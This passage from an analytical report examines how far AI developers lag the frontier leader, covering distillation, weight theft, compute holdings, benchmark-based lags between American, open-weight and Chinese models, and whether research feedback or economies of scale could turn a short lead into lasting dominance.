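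Stopping distillation would therefore slow followers down, perhaps by months, but probably wouldn't stop them competing. Beren (2026) takes a similar view in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. So does Interconnected in *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, and it expects the independent Chinese companies to suffer more than the large ones. Distillation would also be hard to stop completely while the leaders sell access to their models, because followers can buy records of other people's conversations with them. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which it hasn't released to the general public, but restricting access means giving up customers.

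### Theft

A rival that stole a frontier model's weights could use them as freely as those of an open-weight model. In 2023, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model spread across the internet about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

Stolen documents can help a rival too, although they become outdated. In January 2026, an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. Companies have little reason to disclose thefts, so public cases can't show how common theft is.

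Even a completely successful theft of a frontier model would let a rival match the leader only at the time of the theft. To keep up, the rival would have to steal repeatedly or use the stolen model to speed up its own research. It would also need a great deal of compute to run the model for many customers.

### The falling cost of catching up

Followers also benefit because reaching a given level of performance takes less and less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to pre-train a model to a fixed level fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. Later work by the institute put the factor closer to six. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the true factor could be ten or more, and that changing certain statistical assumptions could alter some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

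*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. It covers more recent models, from 2023 to 2025, and includes gains from post-training. Its measure is also slightly different, because it tracks how quickly later developers reduced the compute needed to match what someone had already achieved.

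Matching an earlier model should be easier than setting a new record, because the follower knows what to aim for and may be able to distil the first model. The first model to reach a given level may also have been wasteful, as Grok 3 and Grok 4 may have been, which makes later savings look larger. Newer developers may have trained specifically for the tests, so their scores may overstate how good their models are. So 60 is probably too high for general technical progress, but a figure well above three is plausible for catching up.

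The difference matters a lot to a poorer rival. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute can match one of the leader's models after ln 10 / ln r years:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months |
| 6 times | 15 months |
| 16 times | 10 months |
| 60 times | 7 months |

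The best open-weight models have been closer than this, averaging about four months behind in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The cost need not be falling by more than 60 times a year to explain this, because the leaders don't put all their compute into a single model. A follower with a tenth of their total compute may be able to train a model with much more than a tenth of the compute that a leader's model uses.

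Falling training costs help the leader as well as the follower. If a new technique makes training three times as efficient for everyone, the leader can use it to train a better model with the compute it already has. Cheaper training lets the follower match earlier frontier models, but it can catch up completely only if it gains more from the technique than the leader does.

### Who has the chips

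A follower can't get more chips, money or electricity by copying. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025, measured as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
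| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's computing capacity has roughly quadrupled each year since 2023. By the end of 2025 it needed 1.9 gigawatts of power, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. The company has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. These figures include the compute that serves customers, which accounted for about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

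Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China about 14%, according to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security.

American export controls account for part of this difference. The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 but has changed the limits several times. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering such sales case by case. In April, Epoch AI still described Chinese developers as hampered by the controls. It expected them to have trouble closing the gap over the next two or three years, partly because China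 can't yet make enough advanced chips itself.

Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them abroad. They can also get round some of these limits through distillation, because the teacher model runs on somebody else's chips. Interconnects notes that getting unauthorised access to a model is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips and setting them up.

The leading developers don't fully control their compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024 (Epoch AI, *Hyperscalers control most compute*). Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*). A well-funded rival could rent some of the rest, if the owners were willing and other customers didn't outbid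 it. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its AI business.

### Complexity or resources?

Chinese developers' experience suggests that a lack of resources is a larger barrier than a lack of know-how. They have talented researchers, publish useful techniques and know roughly how the leading models work, but they have only a fraction of the leading developers' compute. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, has said that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening. xAI, by contrast, started late but could buy chips and hire people who knew how to use them, and it got close to the frontier within two years.

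Resources don't guarantee a strong model, though. Meta could afford far more chips than DeepSeek and had years of experience with large models, yet its Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025. Something in Meta's choices of data, design or training didn't work. This supports the complexity argument, but DeepSeek's success with fewer chips shows that developers other than the leader could overcome such problems.

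Complexity also makes compute more valuable. Developers can't predict how their decisions will interact, so they have to run many experiments, and those with more chips can run more. The second premise is therefore partly right, but complexity protects a leader mainly when its rivals lack the compute to run those experiments. The third premise is mostly wrong about know-how, which reaches rivals through several channels, but closer to right about compute.

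That barrier protects a group of companies more than it protects any one of them. OpenAI had about 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, and less than 1.5 times as much as Anthropic. If the compute needed for a given capability falls three- to sixfold a year, even a 2.8-fold advantage gives a lead of only about seven to 11 months. One company would have to outspend the other American developers by much more than any does now to turn its resources into a persistent lead over them.

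## How far behind the leader the other AI developers are

Differences in compute between American developers suggest leads of several months, but direct comparisons of their models suggest that most leads are shorter. Epoch AI compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150.

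### The leading laboratories

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. The longest lead since then was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

Those numbers overstate the competition between developers, because a record-setting model often replaced one from the same developer. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro within 19 weeks, and each set a record. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI held the record for all but about 45 of the 642 days from 12 September 2024 to 16 June 2026. Google led for about three weeks in spring 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and for another three weeks late that year with Gemini 3 Pro. In September 2026, an OpenAI model,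 GPT-6 Astra, again held the record, with a score of 167.

So OpenAI has led this index almost persistently, but only by a very short time. The table uses the same scores to show how far behind other developers were on 16 June 2026, when OpenAI's best model was GPT-5.5 Pro, with a score of 161.3. The lag is the time since the record first rose above each developer's best score.

| Developer | Best model | ECI | Lag |
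|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 2 months |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 4 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 months |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 10 months |

A snapshot like this depends a lot on who has released a model recently. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, while Google's best model was four months old. A developer's lag grows by a day every day until the developer releases a better model, and then the lag drops suddenly.

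The scores are also imprecise. The confidence intervals for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap almost completely, so Anthropic may not have been behind. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and notes that some leads would have lasted moderately longer if it had counted only statistically significant increases. It also recalculates old scores when it adds tests and models. In the scores it published a few weeks earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 1.6 points higher, which would have given Google the record for two weeks in early 2026.

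### Open-weight and closed models

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of three months and about seven ECI points behind the best closed ones between January 2023 and October 2025. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and a gap of eight points. The second average covers only five months, so the one-month difference is not much evidence that open models are falling further behind.

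The rule for deciding when an open model has caught up makes a bigger difference. Epoch AI treats an open model as level with an older closed model unless the closed model is significantly better, given the uncertainty in their scores. If the open model had to score higher, the lag in 2026 would be six months instead of four.

The true lag seems closer to six months. Between the releases of o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro, the record score rose by about 1.15 points a month, so an eight-point gap represents about seven months of progress. The more lenient rule helps identify when an open model might have caught up, but it tends to understate the lag, especially when the scores are uncertain.

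Researchers estimate the lag in cyberattack skills separately, because an open-weight model with dangerous abilities can't be recalled. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro four to seven months behind. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

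The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the Claude models AISI used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Lyptus Research found a similar lag when it compared models by the length of the cyber tasks they could complete, measured by how long a human would need. The Decoder reported that open models were about 5.7 months behind. Epoch AI's newer estimate for cyber skills is six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on a test that requires reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture at different stages of assembly.

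| Source | Models or period | Skill | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General (ECI) | 3 months |
| AISI | Open models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General (ECI) | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Up to early 2026 | Length of cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
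| AISI | Open models from April and June 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The cyber estimates don't show whether the lag changed during 2026, because the organisations used different tests and rules. The best evidence of a change comes from AISI, which compared its own measurements over time and found that the lag was getting shorter.

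In August 2025, Epoch AI found that even open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card took a year or less to match the performance of frontier models.

### China and the United States

Since 2023, American developers have made every model that set an ECI record. In an analysis that runs to about the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have been four to 14 months behind, with an average of seven. For each day, it calculated how long ago the best American model had been no better than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal.

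The 14-month lag comes from the start of the period. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024. Chinese developers then got much closer, but at the end of 2025 none of their models had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

They passed it soon afterwards. By the scores from June 2026, an American model had first beaten DeepSeek-V3.2's score seven and a half months before DeepSeek-V3.2 was released in December 2025. The lag was five months for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, and six months for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May. These lags vary too much to show a trend, but they give no sign that China is steadily falling behind.

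Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but China's average lag is seven months and the average for open models is only three. The two averages differ partly because the rule for open models is more lenient, and partly because some of the best open models in the early years were American, such as Meta's Llama.

America's lead over China is the clearest persistent lead in these measurements. It has lasted for more than three years, and China's lag in mid-2026 was about as long as its earlier average. No American company held that lead throughout. Anthropic and Google have both been ahead of OpenAI at times, but China has never been ahead of all three.

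### The crowded top of LM Arena

Votes by users also suggest that developers are getting closer. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) analysed data from LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The site turns these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A model should win about 64% of comparisons with a model rated 100 points lower, and about 76% with one rated 200 points lower.

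Raman and colleagues used data on 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They averaged the gaps between the leader and lower-ranked models across eight categories of request, including coding, maths and creative writing. From July 2024 to September 2026, the gap to the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61% and the gap to the 50th by 66%.

Some of that fall may have happened because the list got longer. If ratings are spread evenly over 1,000 points, the 10th of 100 models is about 90 points below the leader, but the 10th of 200 is about 45 points below, even though no developer has caught up. A developer can also take several places on the list with versions of the same model.

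Raman and colleagues partly deal with this by counting developers. The number with a model within 100 points of the leader rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, and the number within 200 points rose to 1.4 times. New entrants would also raise these counts, but models from 2026 were typically closer to the leader than models from 2025. The top of the list has probably become more crowded, though by less than the headline percentages suggest.

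On 106 occasions when one of 12 developers got a new top-rated model, the developer improved more, on average, in the categories where it had been further behind its best rival. If the gap in a category was 10 points larger, the improvement was 4.8 points larger on average. This estimate is fairly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 to 7.1 points, but the relationship was positive for ten of the 12 developers.

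Luck could produce a similar pattern. If a model's rating in maths is too low by chance, the developer will appear to be behind in maths and then to improve when the next model gets an accurate rating. Raman and colleagues adjusted for this and used 116,257 individual votes to check how large the effect could be. Chance would account for only 1.0 to 1.4 points of extra improvement per 10 points of gap, so most of the relationship seems real.

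The estimate of 4.8 points mostly concerns why a developer improves more in one category than another, and the leader also improves between releases. The estimate therefore doesn't show that followers close 48% of the gap at each release, and it shouldn't be treated as the copying rate in Gan's model. In a further test, developers improved where their own old model was weak, and a stronger rival made no clear difference. A developer whose model is bad at maths may just have easy improvements left, which it could make without learning anything from the leader.

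Raman and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such catching up. In their model, developers divide their investment among several capabilities to win as many comparisons as possible. If returns diminish, a developer that is behind improves more than the leader from the same investment. Under certain conditions, the gaps eventually shrink to zero.

One of those conditions is that returns to investment eventually fall to zero for everyone. That is a strong assumption for AI, where record scores have recently been rising faster than before. If the leader keeps improving, followers stay behind, as in Gan's model. The theory therefore makes it plausible that gaps will narrow, but it gives no good reason to expect them to close soon.

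Usage has also spread across more developers. On the marketplace OpenRouter, the effective number of developers was 2.7 times as high in August 2026 as in January 2025. This measure gives more weight to developers with larger shares of use, so two developers with half of the market each count as two, but two with 90% and 10% count as only 1.2. Models within 150 points of the LM Arena leader received at least 70% of the use, so customers mostly chose strong models, but not always the strongest. However, some of the traffic comes from software that picks a model automatically.

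Developers also kept some distinct strengths. Cohere's models, for example, were consistently better at creative writing than expected from their overall level. A developer that trails overall can therefore lead in a particular kind of work, which makes it harder for one company to take every customer.

### Why the lags may be too short

Anyone can read the questions in public benchmarks, so developers may train on similar questions or fail to remove the real ones from their training data. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret. Across 17 benchmarks in mid-2026, open-weight models were about four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

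That is nearly double, and it is the most serious reason to doubt the short lags. But the eight-to-ten-month estimate could be too high or too low. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Some closed developers have also had privileged access to supposedly private tests. Both problems make the gap on private tests look too large. On the other hand, private tests may be easier than real work for a company that trains mainly on test-like problems, so the lag in ordinary use could be even longer.

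On the private benchmarks, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The public benchmarks show the same pattern, though the lag is shorter. AISI's private cyber tests instead suggest a shorter lag than in 2025. Each estimate rests on so few tests that nobody can be confident whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

Easy tests hide differences between the best models. If the leader scores 98% and a follower 97%, the leader might be slightly better or vastly better, because the test has almost no questions left that could separate them. Votes have a similar problem. When two models both solve someone's problem, the voter has to choose based on style or length. A model that can also prove a difficult theorem gains no votes for that unless somebody asks it for such a proof.

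This affects the gap on LM Arena more than the gap on the ECI, which combines many tests and can use the harder ones to separate the best models. But the harder tests eventually become easy for the best models too, and the ECI gap may then narrow only because nobody has added a harder test yet.

Leading closed developers also sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, according to Epoch AI. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a follower that seems six months behind is really nine months behind, unless the follower holds back its own models for just as long.

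Anthropic's Mythos Preview isn't in the ECI ranking, but Epoch AI found that it was about seven months ahead of the trend on a combination of about 15 cyber benchmarks. Its lead over its closest rival may have been much smaller, because AISI saw some of the largest jumps it had ever measured from two models in April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Even a perfectly measured lag can stay the same while the gap in ability grows. In the Lyptus Research study, the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. At the slower pace, a leader 5.7 months ahead could handle tasks 1.5 times as long as its follower could. At the faster pace, the same lead would let it handle tasks twice as long.

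The ECI shows a milder version of this pattern. The highest score rose by about 0.8 points a month between GPT-4 and o1, and by about 1.15 a month between o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro. A follower that stayed six months behind would have seen its gap grow from about five points to seven. So a follower could stay the same number of months behind and still become less and less useful to customers who need the best model. This could make a lead of the same length more valuable, but it doesn't make the lead more persistent.

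### Are followers further behind on harder tasks?

If complexity makes AI harder to copy, followers should be further behind on more complex tasks. A model has to combine many abilities to plan a long project, carry it out and recover from its own mistakes. A follower's model might match the leader's on each ability separately and still fail at the whole task.

AISI's cyber tests come closest to checking this. AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill, at four levels of difficulty. The easiest were for technical people with little knowledge of cybersecurity, and the hardest were for experts with ten or more years of experience. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The lag on these tasks did not grow with difficulty, although only eight of the 70 were at expert level.

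AISI also tested the models on long attacks against simulated company networks. One involved 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was only five months behind on the narrow tasks, but it did worse on the long attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model of its time.

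Both open models were therefore further behind on the long attacks than on the narrow tasks. Mistakes that add up over many steps can't explain this on their own. If the leader gets each step right 99% of the time and the follower 97%, they will complete all 32 steps in 72% and 38% of attempts, a much larger gap than on a single step. But if the leader's rate per step was 97% four months ago, it also completed 38% of attempts then, so the follower is four months behind on the full task as well as on each step. For the lag to be longer on long tasks, the follower has to be worse at something that only long tasks require.

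That something could be the ability to combine many skills, as the complexity argument predicts. GLM-5.2 kept up with the newer Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI can't tell from these results whether it was unable to keep a long plan going or lacked the particular skill for the next step. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because there are fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, but says the results were broadly similar on the other networks.

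Other measurements don't settle the question. Open models were about seven months behind on furniture assembly and six to seven on cyber skills, compared with four on the ECI. But the ECI lag is six months by the stricter rule, so most of the difference may come from the method. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was longer on reasoning benchmarks than on other kinds, but the reasoning benchmarks were all private, so the longer lag could come from harder reasoning or from secret questions.

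No one can fully measure the lag on the hardest tasks yet, because no follower has reached the leader's earlier level on them. AISI warned that its four-to-seven-month estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match the jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they take much longer to match those jumps than they took to match earlier advances, the case that complexity slows diffusion will be stronger.

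For now, the evidence that complexity slows diffusion in AI is weak. Followers seem to be a few months further behind on long tasks, but complexity isn't the only possible reason. Training a model on long tasks requires many long attempts, each of which uses much more compute than a short one. Chinese developers have less compute than their American rivals, so they might be further behind on long tasks even if they knew exactly how to train for them.

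## Could a short lead in AI become permanent?

A lead of a few months doesn't make one company dominant on its own, but it might if the company's AI sped up its own research, or if having the most customers let the company outspend every rival. The last premise of the argument for a persistent lead is that a lasting lead ends in a single winner, and this premise depends largely on these two mechanisms.

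"Winner" can mean the company with the best model, the one with most of the market, or one that can impose its will on its rivals. These don't have to be the same company. A developer could keep the best model secret and earn nothing from it while another sold a slightly worse one to most of the world. And a company with 90% of the market would still have to obey its home government.

### How faster research widens a fixed lag

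The simple model of copying took the leader's speed as given. In the full version of Gan's model, better AI makes research faster. Capability starts at the point where AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning, and ends where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. On a scale from 0 to 100 between those points, the speed of progress is

research productivity × √(compute used for research)

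Research productivity rises tenfold between 0 and 100, and compute doubles every six months. The leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 100, including about 15 months to reach 50.

Suppose a follower stays exactly six months behind. Gan's equations then give these figures:

| Month | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5.8 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 |
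| 12 | 29.4 | 9.9 | 19.5 |
| 18 | 100 | 29.4 | 70.6 |

The gap grows twelvefold even though the follower stays six months behind, because the leader makes far more progress in six months than it used to. If better AI didn't speed up research, growing compute would still widen the gap, but only by a factor of about 2.8.

Research feedback can turn a short lead in time into a very large lead in capability without making it permanent. In this model, a rival with half the leader's compute that copies nothing stays exactly six months behind, because its compute always equals what the leader had six months earlier. When the leader's AI surpasses every human scientist, the rival's is less than a third of the way there, but it reaches that point six months later. If progress then slows for everyone, the capability gap closes again, and the leader has had about six months to do something its rivals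 can't undo.

Gan took the 18-month figure from the AI Futures Project's scenario and assumed a tenfold rise in productivity. A smaller rise would widen the gap less.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project could become dominant even if progress was gradual and many projects contributed to it. He accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only ten to 100 times faster. He also claimed that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes ten to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years should give as large an advantage as a 30-year lead used to.

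Kokotajlo thought a project could plausibly keep such a lead for a few years by hiding its own discoveries. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, so he expected them to speed up much less than research. A secretive project could also rely on money from investors or a parent company, as DeepMind did when it was losing about a billion dollars a year. He thought a single AI project leaks far less than a whole economy such as England's, which failed to keep its early industrial technology at home.

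In a note added later, Kokotajlo said that the argument had "made a big mistake". The argument confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, which undermined it. Suppose, for illustration, that the world finds 100 useful ideas a year, and a project needs to be 30 years ahead, or 3,000 ideas, to dominate. A project with 300 secret ideas is only three years ahead.

If research now becomes ten times as fast, a three-year lead would be enough to dominate, but it would take 3,000 secret ideas. The project has 300, which the world finds in less than four months. If only 10% of the project's new ideas come from its own staff, it adds about 100 secret ideas a year and needs another 27 years to reach 3,000.

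The result is different if the leader makes most of its discoveries itself. If every project relied entirely on its own work and they all sped up in the same way, a three-year lead would stay at three years. Kokotajlo compared this to identical cars pulling onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart.

The corrected argument therefore depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from inside the company. That share was probably low when AI researchers published most of their work, and it could become high if a company's own AI did most of its research in secret. Kokotajlo still thought a company with 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably dominate, though he gave no calculation for that figure.

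Secrecy also becomes more expensive as the economy speeds up. Money that investors set aside before a boom buys a shrinking share of the world's chips, while rivals that sell their technology can spend their growing revenue. A government could avoid this problem by taxing the booming economy to fund a secret project, so it seems better placed than a company to follow Kokotajlo's path.

### Hanson's case against a single winner

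The economist Robin Hanson, by contrast, expects complexity to keep any one team from getting far ahead. From 2008 he debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thought an AI's self-improvement would probably produce "a fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours, as *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* recounts.

Hanson sees intelligence as the ability to do many different mental tasks. A system that does them all well needs thousands of good components, and most of the value of innovation usually comes from many small improvements. To get far ahead of everyone else, a project would have to out-invent the rest of the world in thousands of areas at once. Hanson compares this to someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry will involve iron and coal, and imagines a single blacksmith forging all of it. He adds that better tools also speed up research outside the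 project, which limits how much the project gains from them.

Yudkowsky saw a counterexample in AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go without studying human games and beat the company's earlier programs. Hanson replied that we can learn little from one large advance about how common such advances are, just as we can learn little from one big earthquake about earthquakes in general. He suggested checking whether a few papers get an unusually large share of the citations in machine learning, as they should if the field depends on rare breakthroughs, but he expected that they don't.

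*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* later compared some of the two men's more specific predictions and judged Hanson's slightly better. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 as the result of many small changes. That fits Hanson's view, although GPT-4 also used far more compute.

Hanson makes a strong case against a small team suddenly overtaking the world. His case is weaker against a company that already does a large share of the world's AI research, because such a company can make thousands of small improvements itself. If it could run a million copies of a good AI researcher, it wouldn't need one great insight. Small improvements can also add up to a sudden change. The scientists who built the atomic bomb solved hundreds of separate problems, but they couldn't produce even a small nuclear explosion until they had solved enough of them to build a bomb.

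### Is the feedback strong enough?

The best current estimate suggests that the feedback from AI to AI research is getting stronger but is still too weak to make progress accelerate in a self-sustaining way. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) modelled a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help find better algorithms. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster even when the number of researchers and chips stays fixed.

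This happens when

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Each term compares percentage changes. Suppose a 10% improvement in algorithms makes models 5% more capable, which raises research effort by 4%, and the extra effort eventually improves algorithms by another 6%. The next two rounds improve algorithms by 3.6% and about 2.2%, and the effect fades. If the first 10% improvement had led to a second of more than 10%, each round would have been larger than the last.

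Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate from reported gains in engineers' productivity that each point has added about 9% since developers launched coding agents, AI systems that can write and test software with little supervision.

Even a 9% gain per ECI point matters if a follower has to rely on its own model. The best open-weight models were about eight points behind the best closed ones in early 2026. With a gap that size, a developer with the better model would get about twice as much research from the same staff and chips. But Anthropic's best score in June 2026 was only 0.3 points below OpenAI's, which would make a difference of less than 3%. This feedback is a much bigger problem for developers that are already well behind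 than for the leader's closest rival.

The 9% figure is rough. Cunningham and colleagues say the biggest unknowns include how fast algorithms are improving inside the leading companies, how those companies divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They ask developers to publish these figures. A measure of how much code AI writes would be less useful, because writing code may not be what limits progress.

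A shortage of human judgement, data, or compute for experiments could slow research down. A million AI researchers would achieve little if they all had to wait for the same chips. An earlier study of how far extra research labour can make up for a shortage of experimental compute had inconclusive results. If extra labour can't make up for much of it, the feedback from AI speeding up AI research depends heavily on who has the most chips.

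The feedback could also come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half of the cost, and AI makes one ten times as efficient. The total cost falls by 45%. But even if that process becomes free, the cost can't fall by more than half until somebody improves the other one. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it is easy to check whether a change works, such as making models run faster. A leader might extend its lead during a spurt, then slow down at the next bottleneck while its rivals catch up.

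AI may also get much better at research on algorithms without getting much better at other valuable work. The leading developer would then have the best AI for that research, but perhaps not for legal work or sales, so its advantage might not bring it many more customers.

### Do followers get the same tools?

Using AI to speed up AI research favours the leader only if its rivals have to use worse tools. If the leader sells access to its best model, engineers at other companies can use it for their own research unless the leader cuts them off.

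The table adapts Gan's equations to show how much this matters. Each follower starts six months behind the leader and copies none of the leader's methods. The figures are the followers' positions when the leader reaches 100.

| Follower's compute | Model the follower uses for research | Follower's capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the leader's | Its own | 29 | 6 months |
| Half the leader's | The leader's | 65 | 7 weeks |
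| Same as the leader's | Its own | 61 | 8 weeks |
| Same as the leader's | The leader's | 94 | 5 days |

Using the leader's model helps the weaker follower slightly more than doubling its compute would. This calculation assumes that followers get each new model immediately, but leaders use their models internally before release, so the real benefit would be smaller.

Restricted release, as with Anthropic's Mythos 5, reduces this benefit because followers outside the approved group have to do their research with weaker models. This holds whether the company restricts the model for safety or for competitive advantage.

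Inference Magazine's *AI 2027* reviews a scenario that takes this much further. In the scenario, AI has automated all AI research by September 2027, progress is 50 times as fast as it was when the review appeared, and companies no longer release their best models to the public. The scenario is speculative, so it isn't evidence that companies will do this. But it shows how secrecy and automation could together remove the main weakness in Kokotajlo's argument, because a leader could make most of its discoveries itself and share few of them.

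Restricting access to a model gives one company an advantage only if nobody else sells an equally good one. If Anthropic withholds a model and OpenAI sells something comparable, followers can use OpenAI's. So while several companies are close together at the frontier, restricted release is more likely to put the whole group further ahead of everyone else than to put one of them ahead of the others.

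At the opposite extreme, developers would share everything. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a case in which every developer publishes its findings immediately, so they all work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. Real releases fall well short of this because they come late and leave things out.

Current industry commitments don't limit how fast a leader can develop AI either. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, covers safety controls and audits but not speed.

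### Economies of scale

A company has economies of scale if its average cost falls as it serves more customers. This happens when it has large fixed costs, which don't depend on the number of customers. Training a frontier model is mostly a fixed cost, because the developer pays for it once however many people use the model. Running the model is a variable cost, because serving more requests takes more chips and electricity.

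Suppose a leader spends $20 billion on research and training and has 200 million customers, each of whom costs $100 to serve. Its total cost is $200 per customer. A follower that spends the same on research and training but has only 50 million customers spends $500 per customer. At a price of $250, the leader would make a profit, while the follower would recover only half its costs.

A market is a natural monopoly if one company can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. When fixed costs are high enough, competition makes society pay for the same expensive work several times. Water pipes are the usual example, because a second network under the same street costs a lot and adds little.

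The economist Anton Korinek and the policy researcher Jai Vipra apply this reasoning to AI in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). They describe fierce competition among the leading developers but argue that economies of scale could make the market more concentrated. So could economies of scope, which let one company do several kinds of work more cheaply than separate companies can. For example, a general model can write software, translate documents and answer medical questions without its developer paying for three separate training runs. Korinek and Vipra worry that one leader could come to dominate the market. They also worry that companies could use control of chips or cloud computing to gain power over AI models, or use control of models to gain power over chips or cloud computing.

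Revenue can also strengthen the lead. Cunningham and colleagues note that better AI earns a company more revenue, which buys more chips and data for the next generation, and they think this is plainly happening already. But money brings diminishing returns if it mainly buys chips. In Gan's model, a company needs four times as much research compute to double its speed at a given level of capability, so a rival with a quarter of the leader's budget would still do its own research half as fast.

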